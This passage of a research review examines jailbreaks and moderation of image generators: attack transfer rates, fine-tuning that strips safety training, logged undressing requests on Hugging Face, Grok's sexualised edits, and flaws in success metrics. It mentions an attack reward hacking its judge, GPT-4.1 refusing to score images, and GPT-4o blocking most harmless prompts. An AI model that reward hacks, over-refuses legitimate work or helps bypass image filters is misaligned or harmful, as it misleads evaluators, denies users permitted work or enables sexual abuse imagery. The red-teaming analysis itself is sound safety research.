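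The pictures hardly worked on any other model. On Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family, they got no harmful answers. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a different design, they got harmful answers to 10.0% of the 80 questions, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one answer. Rando and colleagues note that in another 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem in other models that read images, even when they optimised one picture against several models together.

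Some of the pictures failed even on the model they were made for. Chameleon converts a picture into a sequence of discrete codes, which makes it hard to adjust the pixels gradually, so the researchers temporarily replaced that step with a smooth approximation. With one version of the approximation, their pictures succeeded on 70.0% of the questions while it was in place and on 0% once the model used its normal conversion. With another version, the rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. The pictures evidently relied on details of the approximation as well as weaknesses in the model.

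This resembles the threshold experiment, in which training attackers under one moderation setting did not help them under another. In both cases, nothing in the search favored inputs that would work elsewhere.

The parallel is weaker for ordinary text prompts. Rando and colleagues also optimised strings of text on Chameleon-7B, and the best of these raised the rate of harmful answers on LLaVA-1.6 by 32.5 percentage points, to 41.3%. Another string, optimised on twice as many questions, reached only 7.5%, below the rate without an attack. Text can therefore carry over much better than pixels, but not reliably. Attacks on image generators are mostly text, and a fluent description depends less on one model's internals than a pattern of pixels does. The poor transfer of optimised pictures is thus a reason to doubt that attacks built from an open model's internal values will carry over, but it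 is less relevant to prompts that a person could have written.

### The same search on four services

Commercial systems appeared to resist nearly all attacks in the re-tests, but Kharlapenko and colleagues also attacked four of them directly. They limited the first stage of the search to 2,500 image requests per service, with three images per prompt, and people checked the results for explicit female nudity. A later stage, which they did not run on Leonardo.ai, reused what had worked best.

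| Service | First stage, human-verified | Later stage, human-verified |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | not run |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.72% | 9.47% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 5.16% | 13.33% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI), default setting | 1.52% | 3.27% |

These rates show how much a persistent attacker with one method could get from each service. They are not carry-over rates, because the search adapted to each service. In the first stage, the rate on Leonardo.ai was about 26 times the rate on GPT-Image-2. Nano Banana 2 and DALL·E 3 differed by about five prompts, which could easily be chance, and their order reversed in the later stage.

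The average first-stage rate for the four services is about 13%, but this is not representative of any of them. Even with accurate measurements, a researcher would conclude that commercial moderation hardly works after testing only Leonardo.ai, or that it works quite well after testing only GPT-Image-2.

This may explain much of the disagreement with *GenBreak*, in which prompts from open models succeeded at rates between 30% and 70% on three commercial services. Two of those services, Leonardo.ai and fal.ai, were running open FLUX.1 models in the test, and Stability AI was running its own model. So *GenBreak* mostly tested whether prompts carried over from one open generator to another that had a company's moderation added.

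*GenBreak* tested two older attack methods on Leonardo.ai, the most permissive service in these studies. Their success rates for nudity were 0% and 6%, compared with 70% for *GenBreak*'s own method. A sceptic about carry-over could point out that most methods failed even there. Someone on the other side could answer that an attacker needs only one method that works.

The direct search also limits what the failed re-tests can show. Three older attacks produced no violations on DALL·E 3, but prompts written for that service produced verified violations in 5.16% of cases, and in 13.33% once the search focused on what worked. Rates for some other kinds of harm were higher still. On GPT-Image-2, a developer who tested only with the 2,048 DREAM prompts would have seen no forbidden images, even though the service's generator could produce them and its filters sometimes let them through.

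## The case that open weights must be judged on their own

If nearly every attack on open models failed against GPT-Image-2, that would be good news about OpenAI's service, but it would not protect anyone from harmful images made with an open model. A person who downloads the weights never encounters OpenAI's filters and can choose which filters to run, how many images to generate and whether to train the model further. Supporters of the third view conclude that an open release needs its own assessment, one that assumes the user controls the whole system.

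### What changes when the weights are out

Getting past an outer filter on a local copy of a model takes no skill. Kharlapenko and colleagues needed a specialised attack to get past the classifier's strict setting in their threshold experiment, but someone running the same FLUX.2 model at home could switch the classifier off.

Protection built into the weights is also less effective when people run the model on their own computers, because no operator notices the failed attempts. If a protected model produces a forbidden image in 1% of attempts, a person who generates 300 images has about a 95% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. A hosted service might close the person's account long before they reached 300 attempts.

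Users can also remove the protection by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional layers, which people can share as separate files. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, says in *Harm without limits* (2026) that LoRA has moved the production of abuse images from technical specialists to ordinary users. The foundation reports that 202 custom models were available on a single dark-web forum in December 2025. Some of them reproduced the likenesses of identified victims.

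Nobody monitors an open model running on a private computer, whereas the operator of a commercial generator can keep records, ban users and pass evidence to the police. This seems to deter some offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen offenders warn each other against cloud services, including xAI's Grok Imagine, because they fear being traced. Some forums ban members who try to use these services. An attack success rate does not measure this deterrence. However, the foundation gives no count, and people on forums devoted to anonymity are probably more cautious than most.

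Finally, nobody can recall copies of open weights. Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, but the ban had no effect on copies that people had already saved. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer, in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

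These changes also multiply the number of people whose decisions matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) maps the supply chain for open models used to make sexual deepfake videos. It counts developers and distribution platforms in the tens, applications in the hundreds, people who modify models in the thousands and users in the millions. A developer can test the model it releases, but most users may be running a version that someone else has since modified.

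### Testing the altered versions

Many users will never run an open model with its default filters, so testing it only with them is not enough. A red team also needs to send plain requests to the unfiltered model to see what a user can get without a jailbreak.

The team then needs to find out how much work it takes to undo any protection in the weights, since a model might refuse every forbidden request on release day and comply after an afternoon of fine-tuning. For open weights, this effort may matter more than the success rate per prompt, which is a reasonable measure for a commercial service.

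Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, studied people who remove the protection by accident. A user might fine-tune a model to draw in a certain style, with no interest in forbidden pictures, and weaken its safety training along the way. The researchers took 11 published methods for making a trained model safer, most of which try to erase a concept such as nudity, and applied each to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then fine-tuned the protected models on harmless data in three ways:

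- full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter over 10 to 20 passes through the data
- tuning only the layers that connect the text to the image, over three to eight passes
- LoRA, over one to three passes.

The main training data came from COCO, a standard set of captioned everyday photographs. In further tests, the team used captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, or artistic and medical pictures. After fine-tuning each model, the team gave it harmful prompts and used two automatic classifiers, NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, to judge the images. Compared with three human annotators on 250 images, the classifiers missed 11% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones.

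The table gives results for five of the 11 methods. The safety score is for the model before fine-tuning, and a score of 1 would mean no harmful images. The other columns give the study's robustness score, which is higher when a model keeps more of its safety after fine-tuning. Ring-A-Bell is a set of jailbreak prompts designed by researchers.

| Method | Safety before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning on non-English data | After full fine-tuning, Ring-A-Bell prompts |
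|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.727 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.384 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.020 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.527 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.011 |

Safety at release was a poor predictor of safety after fine-tuning. STEREO started with a near-perfect score but lost much of its protection after full fine-tuning, while RECE started lower and held up best. A red team that tested only the released versions would have ranked STEREO above RECE.

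The type of fine-tuning also mattered. LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to six of the 11 methods and more damage to four. Most methods did worse with captions in other languages than with English ones, but MACE, which is not in the table, did better on average (0.756 against 0.657). A red team that tried only one kind of fine-tuning could therefore easily miss a serious failure.

Users who check only the quality of the pictures may not notice the damage either. After full fine-tuning on the COCO photographs, image quality improved for all 11 methods, and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before.

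The robustness scores work best as a ranking. The formula printed by Alam and colleagues gives 0.5 to a model whose safety has not changed, yet they treat scores close to 1 as a sign of stability. A score of 0.684 therefore does not mean that a model kept 68.4% of its safety.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also an old model. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, where UCE again held up much better than ESD (0.850 against 0.559 on Stable Diffusion 3). But they tested methods from academic papers, not whatever safety training a company such as Black Forest Labs applies before a release, which could be more or less durable.

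The results probably understate the risk from deliberate misuse, because the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful and the imagined user did not know which concepts the developer had removed. Alam and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an attacker who knew the removed concept used harmless-looking pictures close to it to bring it back.

Commercial services can also have this problem. The researchers' own example is a provider that fine-tunes a model for a paying customer. But a provider can test the new version before offering it, and it still has its outer filters if the test misses something.

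### Requests to open models on Hugging Face

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, has studied what happens when the filters are left to whoever sets up an open model. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026) reports the group's findings on Hugging Face's Spaces, small web apps that let anyone run a model in a browser without installing it. The site's users create most Spaces, and Hugging Face hosts them.

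Bouchaud and Semenzin first looked for filters. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, usually with Stable Diffusion's standard image filter, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The code review could have missed protection elsewhere, such as in the model's weights or in an outside service that a Space calls. The researchers also give no error rate for the language model's reading.

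They then tested whether the missing filters mattered. They identified nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and asked directly for an undressed version. Seven of the nine complied. They used one request and no adversarial techniques, so the test did not measure how well the other two models would resist a determined user.

It also doesn't measure the gap between open and commercial systems, because the researchers tested no commercial ones. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* contrasts the seven models with Gemini and ChatGPT, which have safeguards against such requests, but the contrast isn't based on a side-by-side test.

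For the third part of the study, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces and logged the requests that users submitted over one week. Every user got a generic error message instead of an image. The researchers did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and they kept no IP addresses, account names or device data. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to classify the requests and checked a subset by hand.

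The model classified 73% of the requests as sexual, or about 790. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, the target was a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so any real targets were mostly private individuals. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

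Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, because the ones they studied were not advertised as sexual. It could also be too high. Users who got an error message might have reworded their requests and tried again, and removing exact duplicates would not catch those repeats. Without account data, nobody can tell whether the 790 sexual requests came from 700 people or 70. People whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini had refused may also have been more likely to look for an unfamiliar Space. The figure describes one week of traffic to a few apps and shouldn't be applied to open models in general, whose use mostly leaves no record.

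Even a much lower figure would matter for the third view, because it would mean that many people who want these images make a plain request to a model with no filter, without attacking anything. Studies of how well jailbreaks carry over to commercial services do not describe this behaviour. The study also prompted political attention within days. A letter to Hugging Face dated 30 July, on the site of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited the findings and asked what the company was doing to protect women and children.

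### What the abuse figures leave out

The Internet Watch Foundation publishes the best-known figures on AI-generated abuse images. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024 (*'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The foundation placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme category under UK law, compared with 43% of non-AI criminal videos.

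If both years' totals use the same definitions, the entire increase came from video, and the number of still images fell by about a third. This makes the total a poor measure of what image generators contribute.

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. Its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 312,030 confirmed reports that year, so about 0.16% contained realistic AI material. One report can contain many images, and the foundation cannot see material that offenders keep offline or share over encrypted networks.

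More recent figures come from a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports involved images that the children believed had been faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been edited without AI.

None of these figures shows which generator was used. The Internet Watch Foundation says that open-source systems, its term for models that anyone can download and alter, remain the "tool of choice" for offenders who make such material. Its analysts are unusually well placed to know, since they read the forums where offenders discuss their methods. But without a breakdown by model, the claim can't be turned into a share of the 8,029 items, and the total can't be treated as a count of harm from open weights.

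### Marginal risk

People who defend open releases reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it does not. A model's ability to produce a forbidden image is weak evidence of marginal risk when other tools already produce the same image. Seven popular editing models complied with the AI Forensics request, so an eighth of similar quality would add very little to what someone seeking an undressed picture can already get.

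Commercial generators usually refuse forbidden requests, so for those requests an open model should be compared with the best tool that would comply. The Internet Watch Foundation reports an estimate that open models lag several months behind commercial ones, with the gap narrowing. A release that closes the gap changes little for an ordinary user, but it might let an offender make images of a quality that no tool that accepts such requests could previously produce.

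The argument can also fail when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise total harm by 5% over the previous level. Each developer could fairly say that its own model made little difference, but together they would raise the harm by 63%.

Measuring marginal risk would require knowing how many people give up when a tool is unavailable and how many find another model. The logging study recorded requests but could not follow the people who made them, so it can't show how many went on to a working Space. Without such evidence, both sides are largely guessing at how large the marginal risk is. The seven compliant models make it hard to argue that one more similar release would be a disaster, but they are weak evidence that the seven were harmless.

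A full account would also subtract the harm that open weights help prevent. Researchers could run the threshold experiment and the SPQR tests only because they had the models on their own machines. AI Forensics used an open-weight model to sort abusive requests so that its staff would read fewer of them. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a way to check, without generating illegal pictures, whether someone fine-tuned a model on them. The method relies partly on inspecting the parameters, which requires access to the weights, and it has not yet been tested in controlled experiments.

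### Safeguards that survive a release

The most basic safeguard developers can apply before releasing the weights is to filter the training data. A model that never learned to draw nudity has no suppressed ability for fine-tuning to revive, so a user would have to teach it from scratch. That should be harder, although LoRA has reduced the resources needed to teach a model something new.

Filtering known abuse images out of the training data is not enough. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that a generator can combine concepts it learned separately, so it may be able to depict the abuse of a child without having seen any such picture. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to remove much more, including sexual images of adults.

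Developers can also test before release, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2. The SPQR results suggest that such tests should also cover fine-tuned copies. In that study, RECE kept most of its protection through every kind of harmless fine-tuning, so developers who know that users will alter a model can choose a method that withstands those changes.

Hosts can act after release. Bouchaud has argued that Hugging Face could filter prompts and scan outputs across its Spaces. The apps run on Hugging Face's infrastructure, so it is in a position to do this. AI Forensics said in a 5 August 2026 update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that it had built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate images. It ran the prototype on Spaces and automatically found some that could. AI Forensics says this shows that automatic detection is technically feasible.

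Such scanning would not affect downloaded copies, but it might still prevent a good deal of misuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin say that people who make these images typically use cloud-hosted tools, which take no technical skill, instead of running a model themselves. If so, many users of open models depend on a host that could refuse them. This weakens the claim that releasing a model puts its use beyond control, at least for casual users. Scanning would do little to stop the dark-web communities, which avoid hosted tools.

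These intermediaries are beginning to face legal pressure. An EU ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images took effect in early December 2026. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers both systems designed to make such images and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them.

### Grok and the limits of the commercial label

A commercial service can fail in the same way as an unfiltered Space. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under someone's photograph and ask for a sexualised version, which Grok often posted publicly. A plain request was often enough, as it was with the seven models on Hugging Face.

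AI Forensics also examined this case. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that its study drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women. An automated model classified 2% of the people shown as 18 or younger. "Minimal attire" includes swimwear, so the 53% is not a count of illegal images and cannot be compared with the 73% of requests on Hugging Face.

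X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", according to PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 14 January, xAI announced restrictions on image editing, including a block on pictures of people in skimpy clothing in places where such pictures are illegal, but it did not name the places. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images privately until that day, and that the change then appeared to work in at least some countries, according to its report in the Sunday Times, *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026).

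The fix was incomplete. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters also found Grok sexualising pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had added further restrictions to its standalone chatbot, including a block on pornographic content for UK users.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the company removed the safeguards or never built them. She cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports under EU law did not mention Grok. Her article is commentary, and regulators have not yet ruled on these points. Ofcom, the UK media regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. In February, according to Digital Policy Alert, it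 found that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

Grok's failure weakens any argument that treats commercial services as the safe baseline for judging open weights. In early January 2026, people could use a major social network to undress someone in a photograph, so an open model that did the same added less risk than it would have if every service had refused. The case also shows the advantage of central control when an operator chooses to use it. About three weeks after the first posts in the AI Forensics sample, xAI changed the behaviour of a system with millions of users, at least in some countries. If the developers of the seven editing models released safer versions, every existing copy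 would still work as before.

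## How success is counted

Published success rates for attacks on DALL·E 3 range from 0% to 85.71%. The studies use different attacks and also count success differently. Two teams could report very different rates for the same images if they disagree about which images break the rule or what to divide the number that do by.

### Passing a filter and breaking a rule

Researchers use "success" for at least three outcomes: the prompt and its image get past the filters, an automatic judge flags the image, or people agree that the image breaks the rule. Success rates can differ widely depending on which outcome is counted, because rewording a prompt until it passes a filter often also removes the forbidden content.

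Jin and colleagues define a successful jailbreak by five conditions. The reworded prompt passes the prompt filter, the generator draws prohibited content, the image passes the image filter, a judge labels it harmful, and it matches the original request. The last condition rules out accidents, such as a request for a fake logo that produces a gory picture. But they report the match as a separate score in their results, so their attack success rate is looser than their definition.

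The researchers also measured the outcomes separately on the same runs. They tried five attacks on 400 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter, an open classifier as the image filter and GPT-4o as the judge. Annotators then checked whether the images were harmful. These are the results for three of the attacks on the open model FLUX.1 dev.

| Attack | Passed both filters | Harmful according to the judge | Harmful according to people |
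|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer Attack | 54.00% | 4.75% | 4.50% |
| Perception-Guided Jailbreak | 50.75% | 3.25% | 2.75% |
| SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 8.25% | 8.00% |

The Divide-and-Conquer Attack was more than six times as effective as SneakyPrompt at passing the filters, but only about half as effective at producing confirmed harmful images. It got 216 of the 400 prompts through, and 19 of those led to an image that the judge considered harmful.

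Oddly, the published bypass rate for SneakyPrompt and two other attacks equals the judged success rate on all seven models. Every prompt that got through may have produced a harmful image, or Jin and colleagues may have counted bypasses differently for those attacks.

### Images, prompts and requests

Suppose each image from an attack has an independent 5% chance of breaking the rule. A tester who counts images will report a success rate of 5%. A tester who generates three images per prompt, and counts the prompt as a success if any of them breaks the rule, will report 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If the tester also rewrites each original request ten times, and counts the request as a success if any of the resulting 30 images breaks the rule, the rate is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%. The attack, the generator and the filters are the same in all three cases.

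The rate per image is convenient for comparing two filter settings, while the rate per request is closer to what a persistent user would experience. Comparing one kind of rate with another can mislead. Even "per prompt" has no fixed meaning. Kharlapenko and colleagues generate three images per prompt for their own attack, whereas Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, generate two, which would turn the same 5% per image into 9.75% per prompt.

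The formula for converting between the rates is also inexact, because successes tend to cluster on certain prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues, for example, used their version of the feedback-guided attack to generate five images for each of 75 starting prompts, and their judge counted 11 of the images as forbidden. If the successes had been independent, about ten prompts would have had at least one, but only five did. The formula therefore usually gives an upper limit for the rate per prompt.

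The choice of denominator affects the preprint's own comparison of attacks on DALL·E 3. According to the same automatic judge, the preference-modeling attack succeeded with 1.7% of images after retraining, while the first stage of the team's new attack succeeded with 11.84% of prompts. With three images per prompt, 1.7% of images could be as much as 5.0% of prompts. The new attack would then be a little over twice as effective, whereas dividing the reported rates gives a factor of seven. Kharlapenko and colleagues label the two denominators in their tables, but in their abstract they compare the new attack's rate of up to 13% with earlier methods that "fall to near zero" without mentioning that the denominators differ.

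### What automatic judges miss

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow and unpleasant, so most studies use an automatic judge. Researchers describe the judge's errors using precision (the share of flagged images that are real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge flags).

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured both against about 1,300 images that people had labelled. The images came from several services, harm categories and stages of the team's work. Annotators chose between "no or weak violation", "borderline" and "explicit violation", and only the last counted as a violation.

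The team tested several judges from earlier studies, including the nudity detector NudeNet and InternVL2, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The team's own judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given detailed written criteria for each kind of harm. Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores of 0.7 or more as violations. The table shows precision followed by recall for nudity.

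| Judge | DALL·E 3 (53 violations in 189 images) | GPT-Image-2 (21 in 64) | Leonardo.ai (137 in 258) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% | 88% / 55% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% | 70% / 83% |
| Gemini with written criteria | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% | 87% / 76% |

Suppose DALL·E 3 produced 100 real violations. With a recall of 8%, NudeNet would find eight of them. With a precision of 67%, it would flag about 12 images in total, including about four false alarms. A tester who relied on NudeNet would report about 12 violations instead of 100.

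InternVL2 made the opposite mistake and flagged too many images. Its precision and recall on GPT-Image-2 imply that it flagged about 60 of the 64, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which images broke the rule. Flagging all 64 would have given 33% precision and 100% recall.

NudeNet missed most violations on every strict service that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested, but their introduction slightly overstates how poorly it did. The introduction puts NudeNet's recall on well-protected services at 4–8%, while their results include 12% on an older Google model and 24% on GPT-Image-2.

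All three judges did better on Leonardo.ai, the most permissive service in the preprint. This is probably because a strict service's own filters remove the obvious violations, leaving those that are hard for classifiers to recognise.

This is a serious problem for research on carry-over because the judge's accuracy can change between the source and the target. Suppose an attack produces 100 real violations on each of two systems, a permissive one like Leonardo.ai and a strict one like DALL·E 3. NudeNet would flag about 62 images on the permissive system and 12 on the strict one, and a tester would wrongly conclude that most of the finding had failed to carry over. A judge like InternVL2 could hide a real drop in violations by flagging more harmless images on the stricter system.

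Combining detectors doesn't necessarily make the count more accurate. Xu and colleagues counted an image as a violation if any of five detectors flagged it, so a single false alarm was enough to count a harmless image. If each detector wrongly flagged 10% of harmless images, independently of the others, at least one would flag 41% of them.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested a combined detector of this kind on 433 DALL·E 3 images of violence, self-injury, suicide and hate. The annotators had found 88 violations. The detector found 66% of them, but its precision was only 24%, so it must have flagged about 240 images. This is the most direct evidence against Xu and colleagues' rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3, although the 433 images came from a different attack and may have included more borderline cases.

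### Rescoring three earlier attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge mattered by running three attacks with their original type of judge, then rescoring the same images with Gemini. The curiosity-driven and feedback-guided attacks appear to have run on the local FLUX.2 setup and the preference-modeling attack on DALL·E 3, based on the sample sizes and rates elsewhere in the preprint.

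| Attack | Original type of judge | Gemini with written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 100% | 0% |
| Feedback-guided | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| Preference-modeling | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The fall in the preference-modeling attack's success rate from 52% to 0.3% is exaggerated because the first figure is a percentage of prompts and the second is a percentage of images. The attack generated 30 images for each of the 33 prompts, and three images were successful. Those three could have come from one, two or three prompts, so the rate per prompt was between 3% and 9%, which is still far below 52%.

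The same result is also puzzling because NudeNet, the original judge, missed most violations in the calibration test and so should have undercounted the attack's successes. Instead, it counted 17 prompts as successful, which means it flagged at least 17 images, and Gemini confirmed no more than three of them. If Gemini's labels were correct, NudeNet's precision here was at most 18%, compared with 67% in the calibration test.

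This probably happened because the attack was trained on NudeNet's outputs. An attacker rewarded whenever NudeNet flags an image will learn to produce whatever gets flagged, including harmless pictures, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A judge's precision on one set of images may therefore not hold for images from an attacker trained on that judge's outputs.

### From the judge's count to human review

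The same concern applies to the preprint's new attack, which used Gemini's scores to guide its search. In the later stage on DALL·E 3, Gemini counted 24.44% of prompts as successful, but people confirmed only 13.33%. The stage used 1,500 image requests, three per prompt, so these rates correspond to roughly 122 and 67 of 500 prompts.

If Gemini had been as precise on DALL·E 3 as in the calibration test, people would have confirmed about 16% of prompts. In the first stage, the expected rate was about 8%, but people confirmed 5.16%. The confirmed rates on GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 were close to those expected from the calibration test. The search on DALL·E 3 may therefore have learned, to some extent, to find prompts that Gemini counts as successes but people do not.

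Human review corrects for false alarms, but not for violations the judge missed. Kharlapenko and colleagues selected images for review using Gemini, which caught about 70% of the violations on DALL·E 3. If it caught the same share for these prompts, the true success rate would be closer to 19% than 13%. The calibrated rates for the older attacks could be too low for the same reason, though not by enough to restore their original levels.

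On Leonardo.ai, the rate fell only from 46.10% to 40.1%. The lower figure equals Gemini's rate multiplied by its measured precision of 87%, so it may be an estimate rather than a full human count.

Small changes to the judge's threshold can matter more than the choice of attack. In a related test on 177 DALL·E 3 images, Gemini flagged 77% of the violations at a threshold of 0.7, but only 9% at 0.8. The total number of flagged images fell from about 69 to five. All five were real violations, so a team that cared only about avoiding false alarms could justify the higher threshold, but it would then conclude that DALL·E 3 was almost impossible to attack.

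### How reliable the human labels are

Everything above assumes that the human labels are correct, but the annotators were members of the author team and had an interest in the outcome, because labeling other methods' images strictly makes the new attack look better. Kharlapenko and colleagues do not report hiding from the annotators which method had produced each image. Labels from outside annotators who did not know the source would have been more convincing.

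The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often. Kharlapenko and colleagues report this as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For nudity, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 across services, which the team calls moderate. If two annotators would agree on half of the images by chance, these values would mean they agreed on about 73% to 79%.

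Agreement was lower for the other harms on DALL·E 3: 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Under the same assumption about chance, 0.24 would mean agreement on 62% of images. When people disagree this much, no judge can match all of them, so some of Gemini's apparent errors in these categories are disagreements about what the rule means. Gemini had detailed criteria while the annotators received very little guidance, which probably widened the gap between them.

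The treatment of borderline images may have had a larger effect. Kharlapenko and colleagues count them as failed attacks, but a company might well want to block many of them. Some of InternVL2's false alarms could be pictures that a stricter policy would forbid. The team does not report the success rates of the three rescored attacks with borderline images counted as successes, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 73.3% to 6.7% comes from bad judging and how much from a narrower definition of nudity.

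The team also picked images for the main nudity calibration partly by Gemini's own scores, with extra images from the high-scoring group. Violations that Gemini scored very low were therefore less likely to be sampled, which would make its recall look better than it is.

The team checked whether the criteria worked only with Gemini. Six other models, including GPT-5.4 and two open Qwen models, agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of 582 labelled images. Some models were unusable as judges because of their safety training. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to score 242 of the images. The agreement suggests that different models can apply the criteria fairly consistently, but it can't show that independent people would judge the images the same way.

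### How two benchmarks label harm

Even if every image is judged correctly, a success rate is misleading when the test prompts are not requests for forbidden content. Jin and colleagues found many such prompts in I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 supposedly harmful prompts. Their annotators reclassified 36.3% as safe or unrelated to image safety, and put another 35.1% under copyright, a category missing from the original labels. A harmless picture generated from one of the safe prompts is not evidence that a safeguard works.

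Jin and colleagues had people relabel prompts from I2P and several other sources, and kept 3,750 harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues selected prompts by the images the prompts produced. They collected 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o polish most of them, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o assigned the harm categories, and people checked them. The researchers then generated four images per prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX.1 dev, and discarded prompts whose images did not contain the intended content, which left 6,432.

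For each remaining prompt, people wrote down what made the images risky. The automatic judge receives this description and checks whether the image contains what it describes, which is easier than applying a general definition of, say, illegal trade. With these descriptions, a small open model recognised 91.8% of risky images on average, compared with 71.0% when it had only the category definitions. Zhang and colleagues call this accuracy, but the test appears to have included only risky images. If so, the figure is recall and does not measure how often the judge flags safe images.

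The selection also affects comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 dev, which raises the rates for those two models. Stable Diffusion 3 produced a risky image for 92.3% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 79.0%. Zhang and colleagues take differences of this kind as a sign that more capable models are riskier. They may be right, but the selection also widens the gap between these two models.

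This selection could be useful for studying carry-over. The carry-over rate for exact prompts is measured on prompts known to work on the source model, and people have confirmed that each prompt here works on an open model. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the prompts carry over to commercial generators, since all eight generators they tested were open.

The two teams also evaluate filters differently. Jin and colleagues tested prompt filters on harmful prompts and on 10,000 harmless ones from real users. GPT-4o caught 91% of the harmful prompts but blocked 55% of the harmless ones, which few customers would accept. GPT-4o-mini caught 84% of the harmful prompts and blocked 14% of the harmless ones.

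Zhang and colleagues put each filter around Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured what share of their risky prompts still produced a risky image. They did not include harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have received a perfect score. Their keyword filter reduced the share from 79.0% to 11.9%, the best result for any single filter, but they had compiled its word list from the same prompts they tested it on. Jin and colleagues tested a different keyword filter, whose list did not come from the test prompts, and it caught only 15.6% of the harmful prompts.

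## What each protective layer does to a finding

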